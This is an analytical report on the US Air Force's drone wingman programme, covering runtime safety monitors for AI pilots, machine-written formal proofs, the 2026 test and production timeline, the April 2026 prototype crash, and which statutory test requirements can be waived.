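The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model and the sensor data. Suppose the jet in the example carries heavy missiles, so that its pull-up is 20% weaker than the model predicts. It now needs 1,250 feet to level off. If Guardrails does not apply the full pull-up until 19,700 feet, the jet will sink 250 feet below the floor. If the altimeter reads 100 feet too high, the jet will go another 100 feet lower. Engineers can add a safety margin for errors like these, but they have to know roughly how large the errors could be. An enemy could also jam satellite navigation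 and make the monitor enforce a boundary in the wrong place.

Collisions with other aircraft are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground because the monitor has to know where the other aircraft is and allow for what it might do next. Singletary and colleagues leave this to future work. In an earlier X-62A test called Have Raider, a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other jet. This is unfortunate because collisions with crewed fighters are the accidents that are hardest to rule out by accumulating flying hours.

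A monitor can't judge tactics or identify targets. To limit a mistake, engineers need a quantity that the aircraft can measure reliably and that shows how close the mistake is. Height works well for preventing flight into the ground, but no similar measurement shows whether an intercept is wise or whether the aircraft on the radar is hostile. A monitor could block weapon release outside an agreed area, but inside that area it would have no independent way to tell a friend from an enemy. A person could still decide on each shot.

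The monitor can also fail, so it needs verification too. Suppose the AI pilot proposes a fatal command once every 10 flight hours, and the Air Force tolerates one resulting loss per 100,000 hours. The monitor may fail no more than once in 10,000 interventions, and testers would need about 30,000 successful interventions in a row to show this with 95% confidence. The Guardrails team tested about three scenarios per flight, so 30,000 interventions would take more than 10,000 flights.

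A monitor can fail by not acting, but Hobbs and colleagues also consider actions that come at the wrong time, last too long, end too soon, or shouldn't happen at all. For example, a monitor meant to prevent collisions could cause one by needlessly turning a drone across its leader's path.

But a monitor like Guardrails is much easier to verify than an AI pilot. People write its code to meet stated requirements, so engineers can trace and inspect it as they do conventional flight software. They can also try to prove it correct.

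### Machine-written proofs

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has a stated property for every allowed input, and a computer checks the proof. These proofs used to take experts years, so verification was too expensive for most software, but AI has recently made it much cheaper.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They cover 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into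 the libraries.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI then has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

People still have to trust the description of what is being proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify security code from the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties to be proved. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the proof worthless.

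The method works on more than one kind of processor. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V and the Signal proofs are for ARM. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a program's whole run on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers.

None of these projects verified flight software, but a monitor looks like a good candidate because it is small and its main requirements fit into a few lines of mathematics. A proof could show that the code calculates *h*ᵢ and λ correctly for every sensor reading. Engineers would also have to prove that the code always finishes in time and that rounding errors stay small. Proving that the software never crashes would not be enough, because that would also be true of a monitor that always set λ to 0 and so never saved the aircraft.

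Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes describing the system and its requirements correctly. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Guardrails tests support their argument. A perfect proof of the code would not have prevented the jet from exceeding 4 g, because the error was in the model of the aircraft. Engineers would have found that error only by flying the jet. They would probably have to repeat some of those flights for each new weapons load, and easier proofs won't make the flights quicker.

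Machine-written proofs help much less with the AI pilot itself. Even if AI makes it practical to prove things about large neural networks, someone first has to state what the network should do, and nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of good tactics.

### The evidence that testers could do without

With a verified monitor, testers would need evidence about the monitor, the aircraft model and the sensors, rather than proof that the AI pilot will never issue a command that breaks certain physical limits. The table shows how much this would help with different claims.

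| Claim about the drone | Can a monitor guarantee it? | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| It stays above a minimum height | Yes | Accuracy of the aircraft model and altimeter |
| It stays within its g-limits | Yes, with a margin | How the controls respond in flight |
| It stays in its assigned airspace | Yes, if it knows its position | Navigation under jamming |
| It avoids friendly aircraft | Partly | Tracking of nearby aircraft and their likely movements |
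| It attacks only the right targets | No | Trials of the AI pilot and anyone who approves its shots |
| It fights well | No | Operational testing against capable opponents |

The saving would be largest when the software changes often. Every update to the AI pilot restarts its count of failure-free hours, but the monitor could stay the same. Engineers would verify the monitor once and its record would keep growing, so officials could approve a new AI pilot for flight without asking for all the safety evidence again.

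Runtime limits would shorten airworthiness certification much more than operational testing. A drone that holds formation and carries a sensor could be approved largely on the basis of its runtime monitor, once that monitor can also prevent collisions with crewed aircraft. A drone that searches for targets and chooses how to attack them would still need long trials of the AI pilot itself.

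## What has moved the dates of the US drone wingman programme

In early December 2026 the Air Force's drone wingman programme was ahead of its published plan. But no combat squadron has yet had to wait for an approval, so the public dates are better evidence of how the Air Force buys the aircraft than of how it will clear them for use.

The Air Force calls its first batch of drone wingmen Increment 1. The table lists the batch's main dates.

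| Date | Event | What is known about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win prototype contracts | Start of the prototype phase |
| August 2025 | YFQ-42A first flies | General Atomics had already flown a similar drone |
| October 2025 | YFQ-44A first flies | About two months after its rival |
| February 2026 | Separate mission software flies on both jets | No change announced |
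| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes | An autopilot fault stops its flights for about six weeks |
| 17 June 2026 | Production contracts | Four months early |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires a missile | Followed months of tests with inert missiles |
| September 2026 | Plan for at least 500 aircraft by 2032 | The June plan was for at least 150 by 2030 |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Met a goal set for 2026 |
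| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires a missile | About 20 weeks after its rival |
| December 2026 | First large exercise | On the date announced in September |
| Summer 2027 | Choice of main mission software | Planned |
| Around 2030 | First aircraft enter service | Planned |

### From the first contracts to the first missile

General Atomics flew first, with its YFQ-42A, in August 2025, according to BoltFlight. The company calls its progress from contract to first flight one of the fastest for a new fighter. But it had a head start because it based the YFQ-42A heavily on the XQ-67A, a drone it had already flown (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*, 2026).

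Anduril's YFQ-44A had not yet flown in late September 2025. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that the company planned to fly the jet semi-autonomously from the first flight, and expected this to let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing. According to Aeronautics Magazine, the jet took off and landed by itself on its first flight at the end of October. Anduril may have flown later because it had more software to finish beforehand, but other causes are possible.

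By February 2026 the YFQ-42A was flying with mission software from Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A with software from Shield AI. Weapons tests began at about the same time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, test crews first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles to check its handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and missile, and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The aircraft fired an AIM-120 at a digital target only after these checks, on a flight that the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026) dates to 10 July.

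The YFQ-44A went from carrying inert missiles to firing a live one in about half a year, which is fast. The shot showed that the jet could release a missile on command, but it did not show that the drone and its operator could find and hit an enemy trying to escape.

### The April 2026 crash

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both values to work out how far to move the controls. If a jet's centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot has calculated, for example, a given command will pitch the nose more sharply than expected.

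David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The fault was therefore in the flight autonomy, not in the mission software that worries most critics of military AI. This slightly weakens the case for the plan to verify the flight software thoroughly and then leave it alone, because autopilots are usually conventional code that engineers can trace and inspect, and this one still brought down an aircraft. But the aircraft was a prototype, and engineers fly prototypes partly to find such faults.

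The Air Force and General Atomics investigated together, the company changed the software, and the technical authorities endorsed the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026), 44 days after the crash. Ground tests had continued in the meantime. General Atomics had also built several YFQ-42As by then, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes, so it still had jets to test.

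Those 44 days include finding the fault, rewriting the software and checking the new version. Neither the company nor the Air Force has published how long each step took, so checking could have taken most of that time or only a few days.

The pause had no visible effect on the production decision. The Air Force awarded the contracts four weeks after flights resumed, and Helfrich, who runs its fighter purchases, said the crash was not a factor. The pause may have delayed later tests of the YFQ-42A, which fired its first missile about 20 weeks after the YFQ-44A, but six weeks on the ground would directly account for less than a third of that gap. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A also fired from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A doesn't have. Firing from the bay probably took more preparation.

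Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He seems to mean that the Air Force would rather lose some prototypes and money now than have units go to war without the aircraft, or with undetected faults in it. That policy is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but not for a squadron, where the same autopilot fault could put a drone into the path of a crewed fighter.

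### Production before the software is ready

The June contracts cover final development and the first three production lots. Before awarding them, the Air Force reopened the competition to all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Helfrich said that General Atomics and Anduril won because they could meet the cost and schedule requirements, and that the early award showed their designs were mature.

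The companies had also started preparing for production before they had an order. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Atomics said in June that manufacturing was well under way, and Anduril had used its full-rate production tools and processes to build the prototypes. The Air Force would have gained much less from signing early if it had needed to wait for factories.

Signing four months early may still have helped less than it appears. The original plan implied a signature in about October 2026, when fiscal year 2027 begins. The early signature gave the companies more time to prepare, but the first production lot still has to wait for that year's budget.

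The decision also could not have rested on statistical proof of safety. The YFQ-42A had been flying for about ten months, including the pause. Even on the generous assumption that the prototypes had flown 500 hours by June, one loss in that time shows with 95% confidence only that the loss rate is below about one per 105 hours, if testers count the crash. The Air Force was judging that the designs were good enough to build, which is a much easier standard to meet than being safe enough to fly with a squadron.

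The Air Force buys the mission software under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately". It put six companies in a pool that can sell it software licences for six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won money for the first phase of the competition to be the main supplier. That six-month phase should end in mid-December 2026.

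The licences also give the vendors an unusual incentive. The U.S. Air Force will pay the full fee only if the software provides the combat capability its users need, taking into account operators' feedback and combat performance. A vendor could meet the written specification and still lose part of its fee because pilots find the software useless. This is a sensible way to pay for software whose requirements nobody can write down completely, but it also makes the Air Force's judgement of the software partly a commercial dispute.

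Buying the software separately keeps a late software supplier from delaying aircraft production. But if the winning software needs a faster computer or another sensor, the Air Force will have to modify the aircraft it has already bought. The first lot could be about 33 aircraft, so modifying them would be expensive but probably not disastrous.

### Swapping software through the A-GRA

Every vendor in the pool must keep complying with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the standard interface between mission software and flight software.

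To turn the drone towards a target, for example, the mission software sends a request in the standard format. The flight software on each jet, whether an FQ-42 or an FQ-44, converts the request into control movements suited to that jet. The mission software doesn't depend on how either jet moves its control surfaces, so the Air Force can replace it without rewriting the flight software.

The standard also saves work as the number of suppliers grows. If every pairing of six software suppliers and two types of jet needed its own interface, engineers would have to build 12. With a common standard, they have to adapt each supplier's software and each jet only once, which makes eight adaptations. With four types of jet, the totals would be 24 interfaces or ten adaptations.

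It is much less clear whether the A-GRA also reduces retesting. The Air Force statement in ASDNews' *Air Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft Ecosystem* describes flights with two vendors' software on two airframes as proof that the Air Force isn't tied to one supplier, but it gives no figure for tests avoided. In February, the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a flight, which shows that the connection works but not how much testing each vendor's software needed beforehand.

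Engineers can probably avoid repeating some tests but not others. They can check once that a program sends correctly formed requests, and they shouldn't have to repeat every test of the flight software when only the mission software changes. But they would still need to test how the new program searches, holds formation and intercepts. They would have to repeat some of those tests when the program moves to another jet, because a tactic that works on an aircraft that turns quickly may fail on one that turns slowly. The two jets also carry their missiles differently, so firing a missile may affect each jet's handling differently.

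The A-GRA would not have prevented the April crash either, because the autopilot was on the aircraft's side of the interface. An interface can let developers change one program without rewriting another, but it does not prevent errors in either program.

The Air Force could settle whether the A-GRA reduces verification by publishing how many test flights it repeated after each change of software or aircraft. If a new supplier needed 20 flights where the first needed 100, the A-GRA would be saving a lot of verification. Savings in engineering work are plausible even without this data.

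### A larger fleet and the first large exercise

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that aircraft had begun to come off both companies' production lines, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

The plan for 500 aircraft by 2032 needs much more money than the Air Force has requested so far, and faster testing wouldn't help with that. At $30 million each, the aircraft would cost $15 billion. The request for 2027 was just under $1 billion. Paying for the rest over the following four years would take about $3.5 billion a year. The actual price is lower, but the budget would probably still have to triple.

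Integration with crewed fighters has moved in small steps. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, over a Nevada range. The FQ-42 later flew in formation with crewed fighters, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described real teaming trials as still to come. A year after the MQ-20 flight, another F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls this a key milestone because F-22s will be the first fighters to direct the drones.

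At the start of December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. It is the drones' first large-force exercise, in which many aircraft of different types carry out a mission together. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the drones would join older and newer fighters in an offensive against enemy aircraft, though he expected their part to be small. This would also be the first live run of the whole chain of tasks with the drones.

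Bartlett hopes the exercise will build trust in the drones. He considers that trust as valuable as the technical results, such as whether the radio and the button for choosing a target work. The aircraft have only just arrived, so there are no results yet. Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command and control, so it should provide better evidence about whether drones and fighters can exchange data than about whether the drones can win a fight.

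The trip was also a small test of moving the drones across the United States. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the route at roughly 1,785 miles. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, may fly, so the Air Force would have needed clearances along the way. Trevithick and Altman also think crewed aircraft must have escorted the drones. If a squadron had to arrange escorts and clearances for every long flight over the country, its aircraft could be slow to move even after they were approved.

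The cockpit may be harder to get right than the airframe. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior acquisition officer who wants pilots to understand the software's decisions, warned that connecting all the sensors could "risk drowning people in the data". He wants the pilot's choices to be nearly intuitive. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes this as one of the challenges the Air Force has to solve before fielding, and reports that the number of drones per pilot is still unclear, with past suggestions ranging from three to eight. A pilot who can safely direct three drones may not be able to direct eight, so the Air Force will have to choose a number before it can test the arrangement properly.

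### What the first squadrons may do with the aircraft

Neither the June announcement nor press accounts of Helfrich's briefing list the criteria the mission software must meet by summer 2027 for initial operational capability. This is a serious gap because software that holds formation and launches a missile on command could be ready years before software that can outmanoeuvre an enemy fighter.

The flight tests suggest that the first squadrons will focus on air-to-air combat. Both jets have fired AIM-120s, F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air, and in November Shield AI's software practised combat beyond visual range with several of the drones. An early squadron could probably send the drones ahead of crewed fighters to search, move into position and fire when a person decides they should.

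The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous and says that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests showed that the drones could autonomously carry out the steps of using a weapon "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides to fire and the software handles the steps that follow, but they would be harder to reconcile if the pilot could set the limits well in advance and let the software choose when to fire.

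Trevithick reports a goal of getting the first aircraft into service around the end of the decade, at least two years after the software is supposed to meet the criteria for initial capability. The remaining factory work, squadron training, cockpit controls and operational trials all have to fit into that period, and the Air Force has not said how long it has allowed for each.

In a hypothetical schedule, the Air Force chooses the software in July 2027 and takes six months to install and check it on production jets. A year of operational testing ends in January 2029, and officials review the results for three months. The aircraft could then enter service in April 2029, about eight months before the end of that year. If they failed the trial and needed nine months for fixes and a repeat, verification would use up those eight months and delay service entry to January 2030.

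### How the programme compares with others

GAO's July 2026 annual assessment has no separate entry for the drone wingman, but it covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, so it is a useful guide to what usually goes wrong. If the first drone wingmen enter service at the end of 2029, that will be less than six years after the 2024 contracts, about half the average of over 12 years for major programmes. This comparison slightly overstates the drone's speed, because General Atomics had already done some of the work while developing the XQ-67A.

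GAO also found that several programmes had delayed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates, which makes the delivery dates hard to believe. The drone wingman programme has so far mostly met or beaten the intermediate dates it has announced. That is a good sign, but it hasn't reached the stages where other programmes had the most trouble.

The VC-25B, the future Air Force One, is the clearest warning about certification. By October 2025 the Air Force had approved only seven of its roughly 80 certification plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The Air Force was revising the test plan so it could take over the airworthiness work from the Federal Aviation Administration. Officials hoped this would make technical problems easier to handle, but they called the compressed time for testing the programme's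 biggest risk.

Even on the VC-25B, certification was only one of several problems. Engineers still had to finish designing the interior, make wiring bundles and repair structural defects. An aircraft that carries the president also needs far more assurance than a drone. The VC-25B shows that approvals can pile up late in a programme, but it isn't a good guide to how long a drone's approvals will take.

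Some of GAO's other cases are closer to the dispute about drone wingmen:

- The T-7 trainer went into production in April 2026, although most of its developmental testing won't finish until April 2028. GAO blamed the delay largely on extra engineering analysis, unfinished software, and a lack of spare parts and maintenance staff that kept test aircraft on the ground. So a late test programme doesn't always mean that the tests themselves were slow.

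- The newest version of the Navy's DDG 51 destroyer will reach initial operational capability about three years late because of changes to its operational test plans. This is good evidence that testing can set that date. The follow-on ships are also 55 months behind schedule, but for other reasons, including a shortage of workers, supply problems and design changes.

- The Air Force cut the test flights for its hypersonic cruise missile, HACM, from seven to five, and officials still said they had almost no time to spare. They wanted the results of at least three flights before deciding whether to buy the missile in fiscal 2027. This shows that a programme may shrink its tests to fit the calendar, even without an announcement that it has waived a requirement.

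The T-7, a crewed trainer, is the most useful comparison for judging the June contracts. Those contracts start production of the drone wingman before testing is finished, but the Air Force did the same with the T-7 two months earlier. The early start is therefore weak evidence that the Air Force has lower standards for autonomous aircraft.

GAO recommended that fast-track programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. Buying the mission software separately from the airframe partly follows this advice, since it keeps the immature software from delaying the airframe. But GAO also found that some fast-track programmes ended without producing anything a unit could use. A programme that delivered jets on time but without adequate mission software would be another example.

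### The four views against the dates

The timeline so far gives little support to the view that testing will set the date. The one known safety problem stopped flights of one jet for about six weeks and didn't delay the contracts. Finished jets are not yet sitting idle because their software hasn't been approved. But the drones have only just joined their first large exercise, and the Air Force hasn't chosen the software it would need to test in an operational trial. This makes the timeline weak evidence against the view, since most of the predicted delays could come only after 2027.

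There is some evidence that rivalry with China is a reason for the hurry. When the Air Force announced the contracts, Meink spoke of staying ahead of the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual phrase for China. But officials grounded the YFQ-42A while they investigated the crash, and waited for technical authorities to approve the fix, even though the production decision was only weeks away. The evidence so far suggests that officials want to buy quickly but are not skipping tests to do so.

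The evidence that other things will take longer than verification is stronger for building the full fleet than for fielding the first squadron. The Air Force can't reach 500 aircraft by 2032 without much larger budgets and high production rates. The first squadron needs far fewer jets, but it also needs a way for pilots to manage them, and the cockpit controls and a separate ground control system are still in development. Cropsey's warning suggests that the controls could still be a problem when the jets are ready.

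The idea that testing will limit what the aircraft may do fits the order of the tests best. The drones flew alone, then near crewed fighters, then under an F-22 pilot's direction, and they now fly in a small part of a large exercise. But any sensible programme would start with easy tasks, so the order doesn't show that the Air Force will field the aircraft with only those tasks approved. The requirement that a human decide whether to fire doesn't show this either, since the Air Force presents that requirement as a matter of principle.

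I think commercial preparation and the decision to separate the software have done more to bring the early milestones forward than any change in verification. Separating the software also moved the hardest verification work to after the production contracts. If the operational trials go badly, the Air Force may have a growing fleet of finished jets and no software it is willing to use in combat.

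### What the 2027 software choice would show

The first evidence should come in mid-December 2026, when the opening phase of the software competition ends. Keeping two suppliers would give the Air Force an alternative if one falls behind. If it keeps only one, the choice of supplier is nearly settled, and the decision in summer 2027 will mainly show whether that company's software meets the standard.

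Choosing a supplier on time would be only modest evidence that verification isn't the slow step, because acquisition officials could judge that the software meets the criteria for initial capability before ordinary squadrons have tried it in an operational test. The decision would be more informative if the Air Force published the tasks, conditions and number of sorties behind it. Outsiders would learn much more from 200 completed intercepts against pilots who were free to jam and evade than from a completed list of demonstrations.

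The choice of software supplier should also help show whether the A-GRA reduces retesting. In February 2026 Collins's software was flying on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. The winner's software will probably have more flying time on one jet than on the other, and the Air Force will have to decide how much testing to repeat on the less familiar jet. If the repeat testing takes a few weeks, the Air Force can reasonably expect later software changes to be quick as well. If it takes most of a year, each change of supplier could delay new capabilities by about as long, even though switching the software takes only moments.

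## Which US test requirements are law and which can be waived

When the Air Force changes software suppliers, it can largely decide how much testing to repeat. It has less freedom over a few tests that Congress requires by law. The other requirements come from the defence secretary or the Air Force, and the officials who wrote them can change or waive them.

### Tests that Congress requires

The most important legal requirement, Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the limited output before full-scale manufacturing, until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads DOT&E, must approve the test plan in writing and, after the test, report whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make its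 final decision to expand production until the defence secretary and Congress have that report.

The law doesn't require the weapon to pass its test. The Pentagon can approve full production after a highly critical report, as long as Congress has received it. Officials can also let units use the weapon before the test is finished. The director then has to report as soon as practicable, but units can use the aircraft before the report is done.

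Simulation alone can't satisfy the requirement, which matters for AI pilots that learned to fly in simulators. The contractor's employees can't take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. That exception could matter if vendors' engineers deploy with the drone wingmen to update their mission software.

Section 4171 contains no waiver for the test itself, so a defence secretary would normally need Congress to change the law to skip it. Live-fire testing, which Section 4172 of the U.S. Code covers, is easier to avoid. Crews fire realistic munitions at a system carrying its usual fuel and explosives, mainly to learn how many of its users would be hurt. The secretary can waive these tests by certifying to Congress, normally before full development begins, that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The president can suspend all of Section 4172 in time of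 war or mobilisation.

The drone wingman may not need live-fire testing, because the requirement applies to major systems with features that protect their users in combat, and the drone carries no crew. The secretary could still designate it for that testing.

### Rules that the Pentagon and the Air Force set

Pentagon policy sets most test procedures. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) lists the main instructions, including one from December 2024 on operational and live-fire testing. Programmes must follow these instructions, but the secretary can replace them without asking Congress. GAO distinguishes them from guidance, which is optional. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI is guidance, so programmes may ignore its advice on emergent behaviour and calibrated trust.

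The Air Force controls airworthiness itself and can release an aircraft to a squadron before it has a full certificate. It also divides the test work. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, vendors lead developmental testing, a team at Edwards Air Force Base makes an independent evaluation, and the Experimental Operations Unit carries out operational assessments.

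| Requirement | Who can change or waive it | Needed before first use? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major programme | Congress | No, only before full production |
| Live-fire test of a covered system | Congress, the secretary (on grounds of cost and practicality) or the president (in war) | No, only before full production |
| Most test procedure | The defence secretary | Depends on the rule |
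| Airworthiness approval | The Air Force | Yes |

The hardest test to waive therefore limits how many aircraft the Air Force may build, while the Air Force itself grants the approval a squadron needs before it can fly. A statute alone is thus unlikely to delay the first squadron.

### Which statutes bind the drone wingman

The Pentagon buys weapons through several "pathways". The traditional one, major capability acquisition, requires formal decisions before development and before production. The middle tier is the fast track and is meant to take five years. Urgent needs and software have separate pathways.

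The Air Force has not published the acquisition pathway for Increment 1, its first batch of drone wingmen. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a summary of the programme's budget line, reports that contract specifics and further acquisition details are not available at the summary's level of classification. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on the programme. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List* names the programmes that the Pentagon's test officials oversee, but a place on the list doesn't reveal a programme's pathway, because the 173 systems under DOT&E oversight in September 2025 were on several pathways.

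The June 2026 contracts suggest the traditional pathway. DefenseScoop describes them as covering "engineering-and-manufacturing development and production", and engineering and manufacturing development is the standard name for a phase of that pathway. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) calls them initial production contracts, which would fit low-rate production.

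The programme is also large enough to count as a major one. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) cites an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports that the Air Force asked for almost $1 billion for the first lot in 2027, plus $150 million to prepare for the following year's purchases.

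If Increment 1 is on the traditional pathway, Section 4171 almost certainly applies. If it is on the fast track, whether the section applies is less clear. The legal definition of a major programme, which DOT&E's *Legislation* lists among the laws governing the office, excludes fast-track programmes. But the director can designate other programmes as major for DOT&E's oversight, and would then have to approve the test plan and report on the results.

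Even if Section 4171 applies, it probably won't affect the first three lots. The Air Force needs some of those aircraft for the test itself, and Shephard Media reports that Anduril's first production jets will support further testing before they go to operational units. Section 4231 allows low-rate production to exceed 10% of the planned total but requires an explanation to Congress. The first 150 aircraft would exceed that threshold, at 30% of a fleet of 500 or 15% of a fleet of 1,000.

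The plan for 500 aircraft by 2032 is more vulnerable to a late operational test. If the Air Force has 150 at the end of the decade, it will need about 350 more in the following two or three years. If the test were late, the Air Force would have to either limit production or keep describing very large lots as low-rate.

Software updates mostly fall outside this law. Section 4171 requires an initial operational test before a programme expands production, but it doesn't require another for each new software version. The Air Force could complete the test with modest mission software in 2029, then install a much more aggressive AI pilot in 2031. Only Pentagon and Air Force policy would determine how much operational testing the new version needed.

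### What the F-35's operational test delayed

The F-35 shows that a missing operational test can cause little delay. The jet's formal operational test began in December 2018, and the Pentagon planned to approve full-rate production a year later. Test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences that the jet would face in a major war, so the testers needed the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly a simulated F-35 against large numbers of modern threats. The simulator was years late.

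Pilots finished the simulator trials in September 2023. The director signed the test report in early 2024, and DOT&E says the simulator made an adequate test possible. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that March, more than four years later than planned.

By then Lockheed had delivered more than 900 F-35s. The Marine Corps had declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015, and the Air Force had followed in 2016. Marines flew the jet's first American combat strike in September 2018, before the formal operational test began. Lockheed delivered 142 aircraft in 2021, while the programme was still officially in low-rate production.

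So the law delayed a formal decision by four years, but it didn't keep the aircraft out of service and did little to limit production. The Pentagon later had to modify jets it had bought before testers found their faults. The missing simulator also caused much of the delay, because testers were waiting for unfinished equipment, as they were with the Navy's MQ-25 tanker.

A different F-35 delay is closer to what the drone wingman might face. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s with upgraded computers because the computers' software wasn't ready. Lockheed kept building the jets and parked them. The Pentagon then began accepting them with incomplete software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

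No statute required that halt. The customer chose not to take the aircraft yet, and later chose to accept them with partly finished software. This supports the view that software can hold up finished jets, though the year was spent partly on writing the software and partly on testing it. It also supports the view that officials will accept a less capable aircraft to end a delay.

F-35 updates have remained slow since full-rate approval. DOT&E reports that squadrons received no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Operational testers began dedicated trials of one new software version only in September 2025, the last month of that fiscal year. The office also expected to have too few test aircraft to fly realistic formations, and called the plan for further simulator equipment unacceptable. To update the drone wingman's software every few weeks, the Air Force will need spare test aircraft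 and simulators far more than relief from Section 4171.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. His plan reduced the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive). The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by about two-thirds for fiscal 2027. A further memorandum, in November 2025, required the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

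The staff cuts did not reduce DOT&E's legal duties. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans, and published 43 reports. Its 173 systems would average nearly four for each of the 46 remaining staff, compared with fewer than two before the cut. If the director still has to approve every major programme's plan in writing, Hegseth's cuts could lengthen the wait for approval and slow some of the programmes he wants to speed up.

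DOT&E could avoid a queue by examining each plan less closely, but it sometimes has good reasons to reject a plan. In fiscal 2025 it rejected a test strategy because the programme lacked the resources to check that its simulations were accurate. Reviewers ought to ask about this especially when a programme trains and tests an AI pilot in simulation.

### The Barrier Removal Board and the new offices for drones

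The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not in statute. A law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the board is supposed to remove, along with cybersecurity authorisation, contracting and hiring.

On paper, this gives the board power over most of the approvals an aircraft needs before its first use. It could waive an instruction on test planning, and perhaps parts of airworthiness certification, but not the operational test required by Section 4171. But the drone wingman isn't one of the strategy's seven flagship projects, so the board may never consider it.

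The strategy also sets a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models, such as those staff use to analyse documents, within 30 days of their public release. This would be a poor rule for an AI pilot, because even 150 drone wingmen would fly too few hours in a month for testers to learn much about the safety of each version.

The Pentagon is also reorganising the offices that buy and use drones. At the start of July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would combine the military's scattered drone efforts.

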